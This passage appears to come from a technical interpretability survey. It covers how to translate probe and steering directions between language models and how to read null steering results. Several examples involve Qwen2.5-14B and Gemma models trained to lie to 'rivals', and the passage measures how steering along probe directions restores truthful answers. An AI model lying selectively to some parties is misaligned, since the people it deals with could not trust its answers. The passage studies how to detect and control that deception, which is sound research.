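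To carry a direction from one model to another, we need a map between their activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) derives separate rules for the two uses. Suppose M translates model A's activations into model B's, and N translates them back. If we add δ to A's activations, the equivalent change in B is Mδ, so this is how a steering direction moves. A probe with weights w has to give the same score after the translation. Leaving out constants, which don't affect the ranking:

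wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(Nh_B) = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B

The probe's weights therefore become Nᵀw. This rule and the one for steering directions can give very different results. If B stores A's first coordinate ten times as strongly and its second unchanged, a steering direction of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while probe weights of (1, 1) become (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees away. If M is a rotation or reflection Q, the reverse map is Qᵀ, so both rules give Qw, and the same direction works for reading and steering.

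This gives similarity geometry a practical use. When two models match closely up to a rotation, we can use that rotation to transfer both probes and steering directions between them. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) tested this for steering by translating directions for various concepts from one language model to another. Rotation worked better than the other maps tested, including unrestricted linear regression. Averaged across layers, the translated directions scored 5.6 points lower on the study's faithfulness measure than directions computed in the receiving model.

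The rotation seems to preserve much of what matters for steering, which is a success for geometry. We still have to steer the receiving model to check that a direction has the same role there. The choice of concepts used to fit the rotation also matters. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits the rotation on some concepts, then steers with others whose words have different stems. Its controls include a random direction and a rotation fitted to deliberately mismatched concepts. If the translated direction for a held-out concept beats both controls, its success can't be explained by the rotation having been fitted to that pair, or by the model reacting to any change of that size.

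### When steering does nothing

The simplest reason for a null result is too few trials. If an intervention never works in n independent trials, the largest success rate we can't rule out at the 95% level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With the 25 prompts in the Minerva experiment, this is about 11%. With 1,000 trials, it is 0.3%. Ding and Zhang describe their failure to change answers with a single direction as a "finite-power null", meaning the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

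The size of the push matters too. Jayabahu steered a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had learned to lie to rivals every time. Pushing along the mixed probe's direction had no effect when the push was slightly larger than the typical activation vector. At twice that size, the model told the truth in 57% of the cases where the bit was 1. A researcher who stopped at the smaller push would have reported a null result, but a very large push can take the activations far outside their natural range.

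An intervention can seem to have no effect because the measured behavior is already at its maximum. For example, pushing a model towards lying will seem to do nothing if it already lies in every case. Effects can also cancel each other out. In the Gemma experiment, removing more of the shared features first raised the share of flipped answers to 31% and then reduced it to 10%, because the features removed later pushed the answer the other way.

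Removing a direction doesn't always remove the information. Jayabahu removed the mixed probe's direction from Gemma's activations and found no change in behaviour. But a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from what remained, so the unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the model didn't use the bit. Removing up to eight directions reduced the new probe's success but never brought it down to chance.

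A null result is more informative when another direction succeeds under the same conditions. At layer 32, the ally-only direction moved Gemma's answers much more than the mixed direction did with pushes of the same size, so the intervention worked and the output could change. We can fairly conclude that the mixed direction gave little control over the answer from that layer, but not that the model no longer used the truth. When Jayabahu replaced the whole activation vector at the same position with one from another run, the answer flipped every time, though this also replaced everything else stored there, including information about whether the model was talking to an ally or a rival.
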